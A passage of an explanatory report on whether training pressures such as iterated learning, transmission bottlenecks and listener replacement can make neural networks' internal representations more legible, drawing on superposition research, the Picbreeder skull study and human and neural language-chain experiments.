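# Can training pressures make a neural network's internals more legible?

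## What it would mean for a network's insides to be legible

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic units called neurons. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer.

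Training starts from random weights and measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, as a single number called the loss. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The resulting network works, but no one chose its weights. The network encodes its inputs as patterns of activation, which make up its representation. In most networks, people cannot read this representation.

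Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside networks, mostly try to decode networks that have already been trained. It might be possible to make networks easier to decode during training. Very different sets of weights can give equally good answers, so developers could look for training conditions that steer gradient descent towards weights people can follow. A training pressure is any feature of training that favours some of these sets of weights over others, such as a limit on the data, an extra term in the loss, a constraint on the wiring, or a partner network that must decode the output. Such a pressure may also reduce performance or require extra computing to maintain it.

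In this report, a network's internals are legible if a person, or a tool whose output a person can check, can identify what a part represents and predict what changing it will do. The prediction requirement matters because naming a neuron is much easier than correctly predicting the effects of altering it.

### Why training gives no reward for readable structure

A plain training loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have the same loss, however tidy or chaotic they are inside, so the loss does not push gradient descent towards the tidy one.

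The absolute value function, which turns both 3 and −3 into 3, is about the smallest example. Two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly if one receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their activations. This network is easy to read because one neuron handles positive numbers, the other handles negative ones, and a further weight on the sum would set the slope on both sides at once. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built such a network by hand and compared it with networks trained by gradient descent on samples of the same function. The trained networks matched the samples, but most networks of this kind do not continue the function systematically outside the sampled interval, and changing one of their weights bends the curve without preserving its symmetry. Lehman and Stanley conclude that performance alone leaves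 the representation underspecified.

Real training often includes other terms, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. These terms are also training pressures, because they favour some solutions over others. But weight decay pushes toward small weights, which are not necessarily readable.

### When features share neurons

Sometimes the loss even favours the less readable arrangement. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. It would be convenient if each neuron represented one feature, and some appear to. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* shows one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For language, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example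 of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron they examined in a small language model, according to the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. No single name fits a polysemantic neuron, and altering one disturbs several behaviours.

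The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and recover all five, with a ReLU at the end. Some features were more important to the loss than others. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

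A network can lower its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions, as an example in a plane shows. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1. The network stores a feature by moving along its arrow, and reads it back by measuring how far along that arrow the stored point lies. If two features have opposite arrows and only one is present, the reading for the other is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The two cancel only when both are present, which seldom happens if they are rare. If five features form a regular pentagon, one active feature gives a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours and a negative reading, which the ReLU removes, on the other two. The network has to filter out the false positive readings, called interference, or leave them in place. If features are rare enough, storing five with some interference gives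 a lower loss than storing two with none. Larger layers can store far more features this way, because a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular arrows, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because the network represents more features than it has neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and it cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared although there were enough neurons for every feature. Adding neurons would solve the problem if a shortage were the only cause, but if neurons become polysemantic even without a shortage, a training pressure has to separate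 the features.

### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives vivid evidence that networks with identical outputs can have different internals. It studies networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the image. Plotting any neuron's activation at every pixel also produces an image, which shows everything that neuron does.

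Half of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and crossed the networks that produced them to make the next 15. The algorithm began with tiny networks and occasionally added neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, and in the ancestry of the skull that Kumar and colleagues studied, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later a skull.

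Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a regular layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple, and all three copies look the same as the originals.

In the Picbreeder skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy has 12 layers of disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight opens the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, changing a single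 weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every such change distorts the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected places, and entangled because features that should vary separately change together. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

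The difference doesn't seem to come from unusual activation functions, or from order in the copies that isn't lined up with individual neurons. Picbreeder networks mix functions such as sines and Gaussians, but standard ReLU networks trained on the same images show the same patchwork. To check for order outside individual neurons, Kumar and colleagues replotted the layers along other axes and moved the weights in random directions. They still found disorder in the copy and meaningful variation in the original.

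The comparison cannot show what made the Picbreeder networks tidy, because the two kinds of network share an architecture and a final image but were produced in entirely different ways. The Picbreeder networks grew gradually through mutation, guided by people choosing images they liked, while the others started at full size and were trained by gradient descent to match a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues lean towards the absence of a target as the explanation. They cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) in which the same sort of evolutionary algorithm, when given a Picbreeder image as a target, produced more bloated networks than the originals.

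The setting is also tiny, with three images and networks that can each draw only one of them, and the verdict rests mostly on looking at pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose the weight changes in their figures to show both methods at their best, and published the full set. For large models, they rely on behaviour instead. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in three out of three. They call this clear evidence of fracture, but it is suggestive at most, because they are inferring the model's internals from its outputs, and the skulls show how unsafe that inference is.

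Later experiments showed that the internal differences visible in the pictures affect how the networks respond to retraining, at least when the changes suit the tidy network's structure. Lehman and Stanley, who also co-authored the skull study, repeatedly retrained both kinds of network to change one part of an image, for example by opening and closing the skull's mouth. After 30 rounds, the rest of the Picbreeder skull was still intact, while the conventionally trained one had degraded. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, both degraded.

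Gradient descent does not have to produce patchwork. A separate group, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that it can produce partly symmetric neurons if the network keeps the Picbreeder wiring. Pruning near-duplicate neurons made the structure clearer and cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the results, they nudged each weight and had a vision-language model judge whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. The test is loose because a weight with no visible effect also passes, but networks pruned to the same size by other methods scored zero. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), again including Lehman and Stanley, added a loss term that rewards activations a second network can easily compress. The resulting butterfly was nearly identical, and the neurons behind it were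 more regular.

### Two codes for four objects

Judging order by eye is of limited use, so researchers also want scores. These are easiest to define for a code, a rule that gives each meaning a message. The messages might be sent between two networks or be the activations that one layer passes to the next.

In a compositional code, separate parts of the message stand for separate properties of the input. In a holistic code, each whole message stands for a whole meaning and its parts stand for nothing. Take four objects, red or blue, circle or square, and give each a message of two letters:

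| Object | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

The first code is compositional because the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The second code is the same except that the two blue messages are swapped. Every object still has its own message, so no information is lost and a network can still learn to decode the messages. But the second letter no longer has a meaning of its own, because "a" means circle after the letter for red and square after the letter for blue.

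Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their messages. For these objects, the distance between two meanings is the number of properties that differ. The distance between two messages is the smallest number of single-letter edits that turns one into the other, which here equals the number of positions at which they differ.

| Pair of objects | Meanings | First code | Second code |
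|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first code, the message distances equal the meaning distances, so the correlation is 1. In the second code, each column holds four 1s and two 2s. Because each column has only two distinct values, ordinary correlation gives the same result as rank correlation. Each column has a mean of 4/3, so a 1 lies 1/3 below it and a 2 lies 2/3 above. The products of the paired deviations add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5.

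Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced a stricter score, positional disentanglement, which is high when each position in the message carries information about one property only. For a message of L letters it is

(1/L) × Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the letter in position j, H is its entropy (how many bits it varies by), and I is mutual information (how many bits it reveals about a property). For each position, a₁ is the property about which the letter reveals most, and a₂ is the runner-up. In the first code, the first letter reveals one bit about colour and none about shape, the second letter does the opposite, and both positions score 1. In the second code the first letter still scores 1. The second letter, taken alone, reveals nothing about colour and nothing about shape, so it scores 0,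 and the average is 0.5. The two measures thus disagree about how bad the second code is. Half of it is still perfectly readable.

Compositional codes are a minority even here. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages, 8 are compositional, and the other 16 each score −0.5 and 0.5. With three colours, three shapes and an alphabet of three letters, the share falls to 72 in 362,880, or one in 5,040. A loss that depends only on whether the message identifies the object is the same for all these codes.

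Both scores also depend on which properties the researcher lists. If the researcher instead describes the same objects by colour and by whether each is a "red circle or blue square", the second code becomes the perfectly compositional one. That grouping is contrived for shapes, but nobody has the right list of properties for the inside of a real network.

### Compositional, general, readable

Networks can handle new combinations, such as a blue circle after training on blue squares and red circles, even when their code scores low on a measure of compositionality, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Chaabouni and colleagues tested the link with a game in which one network saw an object with two to four properties and sent a message, and another had to reconstruct the object from the message. They held back a tenth of all combinations for testing. Success on these new combinations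 correlated significantly with at least one of three compositionality scores in only 4 of 141 settings of the game. In one setting that they examined closely, positional disentanglement, one of the three scores, ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 among codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations.

Compositionality predicted generalization better than the reverse, though this depended on how compositionality was scored. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% passed 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% of those with topographic similarity above 0.5. So generalization is poor evidence of a compositional code, but a high score on positional disentanglement, the stricter measure, is fair evidence of generalization.

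Chaabouni and colleagues say that compositional codes are easier for humans to read, and cite their own difficulty with entangled codes as evidence, but they did not test any readers. Their claim is surely true as a tendency. One of their languages, with a score of 0.70, used three letters for two properties. The third letter alone identified one property 89% of the time, the second identified the other 68% of the time, and the first mostly resolved the ambiguous cases. A person with two dictionaries could read most of it. But compositionality is neither necessary nor sufficient for legibility to people. The second code for the four objects scores badly, yet anyone can learn it in a minute. A network could also have a separate neuron for each of a thousand properties that no human has a word for, which would make it perfectly compositional but very hard for people to understand.

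The reasoning text that many language models write before they answer is a separate matter, because it is an output. Studying it belongs to what Barez and colleagues call behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box. The text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Kumar and colleagues mention an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) of how Claude, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked with rough magnitudes, something like "around 40" plus "around 50". A written explanation about carrying the one would be readable and give the right sum, but it would be wrong about what that part of the network did.

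### What researchers measure

Code scores are exact and easy to compute, but they require that list of properties in advance and miss any structure the list leaves out. Other experiments measure the size of a circuit, the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, although a small circuit can still consist of parts that nobody can name.

Another approach is to check whether an interpretability tool can recover a trait that researchers already know about, often because they planted it. Researchers can then compare the tool's output with a known answer, which is rarely available in this field. But a planted trait may be easier to find than the ones a network learns unprompted, and researchers can't score the recovery of a trait nobody thought of. Finding a trait in the activations also doesn't show that the network uses it, so Barez and colleagues count something as a feature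 only if it has a causal effect on what the model does. Tests with people come closest to the definition of legibility, though the results depend on which neurons and examples the experimenters choose to show.

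## Artificial languages passed down chains of people

The idea that learning conditions can turn a holistic code into a compositional one comes from research on the origins of human language. A child hears only a small sample of the sentences in a language, and later produces sentences that other children learn from. In the late 1990s, several researchers began to suspect that this cycle could explain why languages have rules. A child can work out an unfamiliar phrase from other phrases if it follows a general pattern, but an arbitrary label is lost unless the child hears it. After many generations, most of what remains should follow patterns.

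In iterated learning, each new learner learns from the previous learner's output. The transmission bottleneck is the limit on how much of the previous learner's language the new learner sees before having to use it.

### Simulated speakers

Hurford (2000), in *Social Transmission Favours Linguistic Generalization*, simulated a community that starts with no words. Its members talk about a few characters, including Fiona and Bertie. When a speaker must express "Fiona likes Bertie" and has no rule for it, the speaker can either utter a random syllable for the whole statement or pick a random order for its three parts and find or invent a syllable for each. The listener then stores either a label for that one statement or an ordering rule for all statements of that type.

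General rules prevail even though nothing in the program rewards useful expressions. An ordering rule shapes every statement of its type, so the next generation hears far more evidence for it than for a label that is used only when one particular statement comes up.

Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), in *Iterated Learning*, turned this argument into a calculation. Suppose there are N objects, each described by F features (such as colour), and each feature has V possible values (such as red). A learner sees R randomly chosen objects along with their names. In a holistic language, it can name an object only if that object was in the sample, and the chance of this is

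1 − (1 − 1/N)^R

In a compositional language, the learner needs to have met each of the object's F values somewhere in the sample, on any object. If each value belongs to one object in V, the chance is

[1 − (1 − 1/V)^R]^F

This simplifies their formula, which also allows for objects with identical descriptions. V is usually much smaller than N, so a particular value turns up far more often than a particular object.

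Kirby (2007), in *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning*, simulated a case with 100 objects and 50 observations. A particular object has a 39% chance of appearing in the sample. If each feature has two values, the chance that a particular value never appears is about one in a quadrillion. Speakers of the holistic language could name 45% of the objects after one generation (slightly more than 39%, because some objects shared a name), then 22%, 13% and 8% after the next three. By the eighth generation they could name none. Speakers of a compositional language with eight two-valued features could still name every object.

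The advantage depends on learners seeing few examples, because a learner who sees almost everything can memorise it. It also depends on the objects sharing features, so that learning about one helps with others. Smith and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks if there are so many possible features and values that the objects hardly overlap.

The calculation compares two finished languages, so it can't show how one might turn into the other. To study that change, Smith and colleagues simulated each learner as a simple network that links meanings and parts of meanings to signals and parts of signals. Each example strengthens the links between the items that occur in it and weakens the links between those items and everything else. To speak, the learner picks the signal with the strongest links to the meaning. Most languages stayed holistic in 1,000 runs where each learner saw the name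 of every object. In another 1,000 runs, learners saw only 40% of the objects, and highly compositional languages were common after 50 generations, especially when the objects resembled one another. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of this bottleneck, because the published runs with it also had more objects.

These simulations also give the learners a lot of help. The meanings are already divided into features, and each learner is shown which meaning goes with which signal. Kirby's version even assumes that learners split every signal into the right parts. The inner layers of a neural network are trained without this help.

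### An alien language with 27 words

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested the idea on 80 university students. They used 27 pictures, each showing a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. A computer gave each picture a random label of two to four syllables. The first student in each chain saw 14 pictures with their labels, six times each, and then had to type the "alien" word for all 27. These answers became the language for the next student, who saw a new random selection of 14. Each of the two experiments had four chains of ten students.

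The students didn't know they were part of a chain. They were trying to reproduce the language rather than improve it, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

The bottleneck argument makes a clear prediction here. An arbitrary label has a 14 in 27 chance of reaching the next student. Even if the students had perfect memories, fewer than four of the original 27 labels would, on average, survive three generations. A compositional language needs only nine parts, one for each colour, shape and movement. "Red" appears in nine pictures, so it is missing from the sample only if all 14 come from the other 18. The chance of this is

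C(18,14) / C(27,14) = 3,060 / 20,058,300

or about one in 6,555, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance that any of the nine parts is missing is nine times as large, or about one in 728. A compositional language would thus have a 99% chance of getting through ten perfect learners with every part in every sample.

In the first experiment, the languages became much easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues measured error as the number of single-letter edits needed to turn a student's word into the previous student's, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Error fell by an average of 0.75 over the chain. Some students near the end reproduced the previous student's entire language without a mistake, including words for the 13 pictures they had not seen.

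But the languages had lost most of their words rather than become compositional. The four chains ended with two, four, five and four words for 27 pictures. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge" and everything that spiralled was called "poi", while bouncing things had a separate word for each shape. That language is easy to learn from half the pictures because its words cover orderly groups. All four chains lost colour, and one student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens." Nobody could use the final languages to tell a red square from a blue one.

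The limiting case is a degenerate language, which has one word for everything. Such a language is the easiest to learn, and the experiment did not penalise ambiguity. *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) points out that the simulations had missed this because their learners typically had a built-in preference for giving each meaning its own word. The 2003 network has such a preference, since seeing a signal with one meaning weakens the signal's links to all other meanings. A simulation by Brighton, Smith and Kirby (2005) had already shown that languages collapse without this preference.

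In the second experiment, whenever several pictures in a student's training sample had the same word, Kirby and colleagues removed all but one of those pictures. The students received the same instructions as before and had no way of knowing about this filter. This time the chains ended with 12 to 23 words, and the error still fell by 0.43. By the ninth generation of one chain, the words had separate parts for colour, shape and movement, except "renana", the word for a bouncing red circle.

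That language is the clearest example, and the overall result was less tidy. Kirby and colleagues scored structure with a measure much like topographic similarity and compared the result with the scores of randomly shuffled labels. Structure rose by an average of 6.8 standard deviations of the shuffled scores, but the increase varied a lot between the four chains. Besides penalising ambiguity, the filter left fewer examples to learn from because it removed pictures, so an ambiguous language also faced a tighter bottleneck. The basic finding has held up in a replication by Beckner and colleagues with more statistical power, which Smith (2018) cites in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*.

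### Partners who have to understand each other

Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith (2015) replaced the filter with real communication. Kirby (2017) describes the experiment in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. Two people learned random labels for 12 pictures of three shapes, each in four textures. They then played a game, taking turns to send a word from which the other had to pick out the right picture. In the chains, a new pair learned the words that one member of the previous pair had used last. In the comparison condition, the same pair kept playing.

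When the languages were passed to new pairs of people, the words developed a beginning that stood for the shape and an ending that stood for the texture, or the other way round. The random labels hardly changed when the same pair used them throughout. Two people who keep using 12 arbitrary words can memorise them.

The 2008 and 2015 results fit together as follows:

| New learners | Need to tell meanings apart | Experiment | Typical language |
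|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2008, no filter | Degenerate, or a few words for large groups |
| No | Yes | 2015, same pair throughout | Holistic |
| Yes | Yes | 2008 with filter; 2015 with new pairs | Compositional |

Later work on neural networks borrows the claim that structure needs two pressures, one to compress and one for expressivity, the ability of a code to give different meanings different messages. Pressure to compress, on its own, gives degenerate languages, while pressure for expressivity alone leaves holistic languages as they are. Together they produce compositional languages. For the alien pictures, a learner has to remember one word in a degenerate language, nine parts in a compositional one and 27 words in a holistic one. The two pressures together favor the compositional language because it is the shortest of the three that still distinguishes all the pictures.

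Smith and colleagues (2013) separated the two pressures in a simulation with four meanings and four possible messages, which allow 256 languages. The learners preferred languages with short descriptions. When new learners kept arriving and speakers had no reason to avoid ambiguity, degenerate languages took over. When the same pair kept talking and avoided ambiguous words, the original holistic language persisted. Compositional languages dominated only when there were both new learners and a penalty for ambiguity.

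Compositional languages can emerge without new learners, contrary to what the 2015 study argued. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019), people in groups of four talked in changing pairs about a growing set of things. The groups developed compositional languages even though no one new joined. Raviv and colleagues argue that remembering several people's unrelated words for ever more things is too hard, so communication can create a pressure to compress. They also note that the pairs in the 2015 study got to know every picture, so no part of the language was hidden from them.

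Smith, who co-wrote the 2015 study, accepts a similar qualification. In a simulation from that study, compositional languages could emerge within a single pair if the two had seen little of the language beforehand or remembered only their last few exchanges. A later experiment found that pairs of people with minimal training reorganise a language while using it. So the evidence supports the need for both pressures, but new learners and missing examples are each only one source of compression.

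### Do chains only reveal what learners already prefer?

Perhaps compositional languages emerge simply because the learners favour them from the start. Griffiths and Kalish made this objection precise by modelling each learner as a Bayesian. Such a learner starts with a probability for each language, called the prior, and updates these probabilities using the examples it hears to get the posterior. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005) showed that chains of such learners converge to the prior, meaning that the probability of a learner using a given language approaches that language's prior probability. *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* (2007) specifies that this holds when learners sample from the posterior, so that they choose a language 30% of the time if its posterior probability is 30%.

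The core of the proof is short. Write P(h) for the prior probability of language h, and P(d|h) for the probability that a speaker of h produces the examples d. Suppose one generation's languages are distributed exactly according to the prior. The probability that a learner in the next generation chooses language h′ is then

Σ_d P(h′|d) Σ_h P(d|h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′|d) P(d) = P(h′)

The inner sum is the overall probability of hearing d, and averaging the posterior over everything the learner might hear gives back the prior. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there, and under mild conditions it gets there from any starting language. The bottleneck then affects how quickly the chain reaches the prior, but not which languages eventually appear.

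The result changes if learners choose the most probable language instead of sampling. Suppose the learners' prior gives language A a probability of 60% and language B 40%. Each utterance points to the speaker's language 70% of the time and to the other language 30%. If learners sample, 60% of them will speak A in the long run, however many utterances each learner hears.

Now suppose each learner hears two utterances and picks the more probable language. If the utterances point to different languages, the learner picks A because the prior favours it. A learner taught by a B speaker switches to A unless both utterances point to B, so the chance of switching is 1 − 0.49, or 51%. A learner taught by an A speaker switches to B only if both utterances point to B, which happens 9% of the time. In the long run, the share of A speakers is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.09), or 85%.

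A prior of 51% or 80% would give the same 85%, because here the prior only breaks ties. With ten utterances per learner, ties are rarer and the share falls to 76%. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths found this pattern in a 2007 model of regular and irregular languages, according to Kirby's 2017 review. Any preference for regularity had the same effect, however weak or strong, and tighter bottlenecks produced more regular languages. Griffiths thus helped answer his own objection, at least for learners who pick the most probable language, though even their chains can only amplify an existing preference.

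The students in both 2008 experiments had the same kind of background and instructions, yet one experiment produced a few vague words and the other produced words with parts. Kirby and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if the students had merely imposed the habits of their native language. The difference shows that the conditions matter as well as the students' preferences. But no experiment on adults can show that compositional languages would emerge among people who had never spoken one.

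The 2015 study also included a simulation, because simulated learners have no native language. Its learners had only a general preference for languages with short grammars, and it reproduced the human results. But someone still had to define "short". In the 2013 version, the formula for the prior explicitly favours languages in which a feature value always goes with the same letter in the same position. Among the languages that distinguish all four meanings, the compositional ones won, and they also had the highest prior probability.

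Kirby's review also describes an experiment with baboons by Claidière and colleagues (2014). A baboon briefly saw four lit squares in a four-by-four grid and got food if it then touched at least three of them. Its responses became the patterns for the next baboon. After 12 generations, the set of 50 patterns had become easier to copy and contained many tetrominoes, the connected four-square shapes used in Tetris. Tetrominoes were no easier to copy when they appeared singly among random patterns, so the advantage came from the set as a whole. Because baboons have no language, the experiment shows that chains can produce regularity without it. The patterns had no meanings, so the experiment leaves open whether chains would also produce a compositional code.

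A chain of non-human learners favours whatever those learners find simple. Kirby argues that some preference for simplicity is probably a feature of any reasonable learning system, and early simulations with very different kinds of learner, including neural networks, all produced compositional languages. That is encouraging, but what counts as simple depends on how a learner represents things. The students' languages lost colour and kept shape and movement, which fits a known human tendency to expect words to refer to shapes. A neural network might keep distinctions that people would never think of, such as the "red circle or blue square" grouping, and the next network could learn such a code easily even if people struggled to read it. The human chains made languages easier for people to learn because every word had to pass through a person's memory, a safeguard that a chain made up only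 of networks lacks.

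## Neural networks taught by earlier networks

A chain of only neural networks can still arrive at a compositional code, provided such codes are easier for networks to learn than holistic ones. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this most clearly. Kirby, who ran the human experiments, was a co-author.

The networks play a game in which a speaker network sees an object and sends a message to a listener network. The listener also gets several candidate objects, and both networks earn a reward if it picks the right one. Each object has two properties with eight possible values each, such as eight colours and eight shapes, which makes 64 objects. In the basic version, a message is two letters from an alphabet of eight, so there are also 64 messages. A speaker that picked an unambiguous code at random would have about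 one chance in 4 × 10⁷⁹ of getting a compositional one, and the game doesn't reward compositional codes more than other unambiguous codes.

### Imitate, play, record

Ren and colleagues ran the procedure for 80 generations. Each generation begins with a new speaker and a new listener, both with random weights, and has three phases:

1. **Learning.** The speaker practises reproducing the previous speaker's messages, but only for a limited number of steps. The listener then practises on the new speaker's messages while the speaker stays fixed.
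2. **Interaction.** The two play the game. Whenever the listener picks the right object, the training algorithm makes both networks more likely to repeat what they just did.
3. **Transmission.** The speaker names the objects, and the program records the pairs of objects and messages for the next speaker to imitate.

The first speaker imitates random messages. For comparison, Ren and colleagues also let a single pair play throughout, without replacing either network.

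All versions ended up playing almost perfectly, but their topographic similarity differed, averaging 0.99 over the last ten generations of the chain and about 0.3 for the pair that was never reset. In one of that pair's languages, "dg" meant a red star, a red diamond or a red capsule, and the letters followed no clear rule. In a language from the chain with a topographic similarity of 0.93, the first letter gave the colour and the second gave the shape. Someone with a dictionary of eight colours and another of eight shapes could correctly predict 61 of the 64 messages, and two of the three exceptions had swapped messages.

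The structured languages also worked better on new objects. When Ren and colleagues held back eight objects during training, pairs from the chain identified 85% of them, compared with 14% for the unreplaced pair. When they held back half of the objects, the figures were 56% and 10%. Most of the benefit came from replacing the speaker. Chains that replaced only the speaker identified 60% of the eight held-back objects, while chains that replaced only the listener identified 9%.

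The results held up when the messages had more capacity than they needed. With an alphabet of 72 letters instead of eight, the average score was still 0.79. With three-letter messages, it was between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the size of the alphabet.

### Why unfinished imitation helps

The learning phase makes the language more compositional, because a network partway through learning a language has picked up its regular parts first. The two codes for four objects from the first section show why. Suppose a speaker learns that the message for a red circle ends in "a". The same change to its weights makes that ending more likely for similar objects, such as the blue circle and the red square. In the compositional code, this is right for the blue circle and wrong for the red square, while in the holistic code it is wrong for both.

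Each property value also has its own input to the network, so all circles share some weights. In the compositional code, every circle strengthens the link between "circle" and a final "a". In the holistic code, red circles strengthen this link and blue circles weaken it, so the network can't get the last letter right until it has learned a rule about combinations of colour and shape, which takes longer.

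Ren and colleagues tested this by teaching ready-made languages to new networks. Both speakers and listeners learned a perfectly compositional language faster than a shuffled version of it. The researchers also tracked a speaker's own messages as it learned a poorly structured language. The messages' topographic similarity first rose above that of the language being learned, then fell back as the speaker memorised the exceptions. If imitation stops near the peak, the speaker passes on a language with more structure than it received, and the next speaker starts from that language.

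As this predicts, both too little and too much imitation lowered topographic similarity. With 100 steps of imitation, speakers learned almost nothing from their predecessors, and topographic similarity ended at 0.20. It reached 0.94 with 2,000 steps and 0.84 with 8,000.

The bottleneck here is limited training time, whereas the students who learned the alien language had too few examples. A speaker can see the message for every object, but its training stops before it can memorise them all. The game creates pressure for expressivity because an ambiguous message often makes the listener pick the wrong object. Even when Ren and colleagues added enough examples of a one-word language to make up more than half of the training data, the chain still produced far more structure than the pair that was never replaced.

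Structure also helps networks other than tiny speakers and listeners. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) compared languages with different amounts of compositional structure. Small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) and a large language model both generalised more systematically from the more structured languages. Separately trained networks also agreed with one another more often when the language was more structured.

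### New listeners for an old speaker

Replacing only the listener should also put some pressure on the speaker, because the speaker has to keep teaching its language to beginners. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested this with a similar game about 32 objects. A single speaker played for all 300,000 steps, with no imitation phase. In one condition it kept the same listener, and in the other it got a new, untrained listener every 6,000 steps, 50 in all.

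Both conditions reached about 97% accuracy. The languages from the reset condition were easier to teach to fresh listeners, and their topographic similarity rose to 0.59 on average, while it fell to 0.51 when the listener stayed the same. Li and Bowling ran each condition 1,000 times, so the difference is real, but small. The average language from the reset condition was still far from compositional, although one of the better languages scored 0.97. These results fit Ren and colleagues' finding that replacing only the listener does little.

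The replacement also has to be abrupt. Topographic similarity stayed at around 0.56 when Li and Bowling replaced ten listeners at staggered times, but rose to 0.59 again when they replaced all ten at once. Although a staggered group always includes some beginners, most of its listeners already know the language, so the speaker loses little reward by confusing the newest one.

In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) replaced agents on both sides of a conversation from time to time. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and the other had to find out two of these properties in two rounds of single-symbol messages. There were five agents of each kind, paired at random, and each replacement swapped one agent of each kind for a new one. The new agents had no separate training and learned the language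 by playing with agents that already knew it.

For the test, Cogswell and colleagues withheld every object with certain pairs of properties, such as everything both green and dotted. Accuracy on these objects rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Groups with replacement scored higher than groups without it in every setting, over 16 trials each. It made little difference whether the program replaced the oldest agents, the worst or random ones. The highest scores came from an artificial setting in which the agents had barely enough symbols for the task and one of them couldn't remember its previous reply.

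Cogswell and colleagues treat these gains in generalization as gains in compositionality, but in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, generalization was poor evidence that a code was compositional.

### When the chain adds little

Other attempts to build neural chains have had much weaker results. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (Perkins, 2021) began with the simplest design, in which each network learned only from a sample of its predecessor's messages. The languages collapsed until nearly every meaning had the same message. Removing duplicates from the training sample, as Kirby and colleagues had done with their students, hardly helped.

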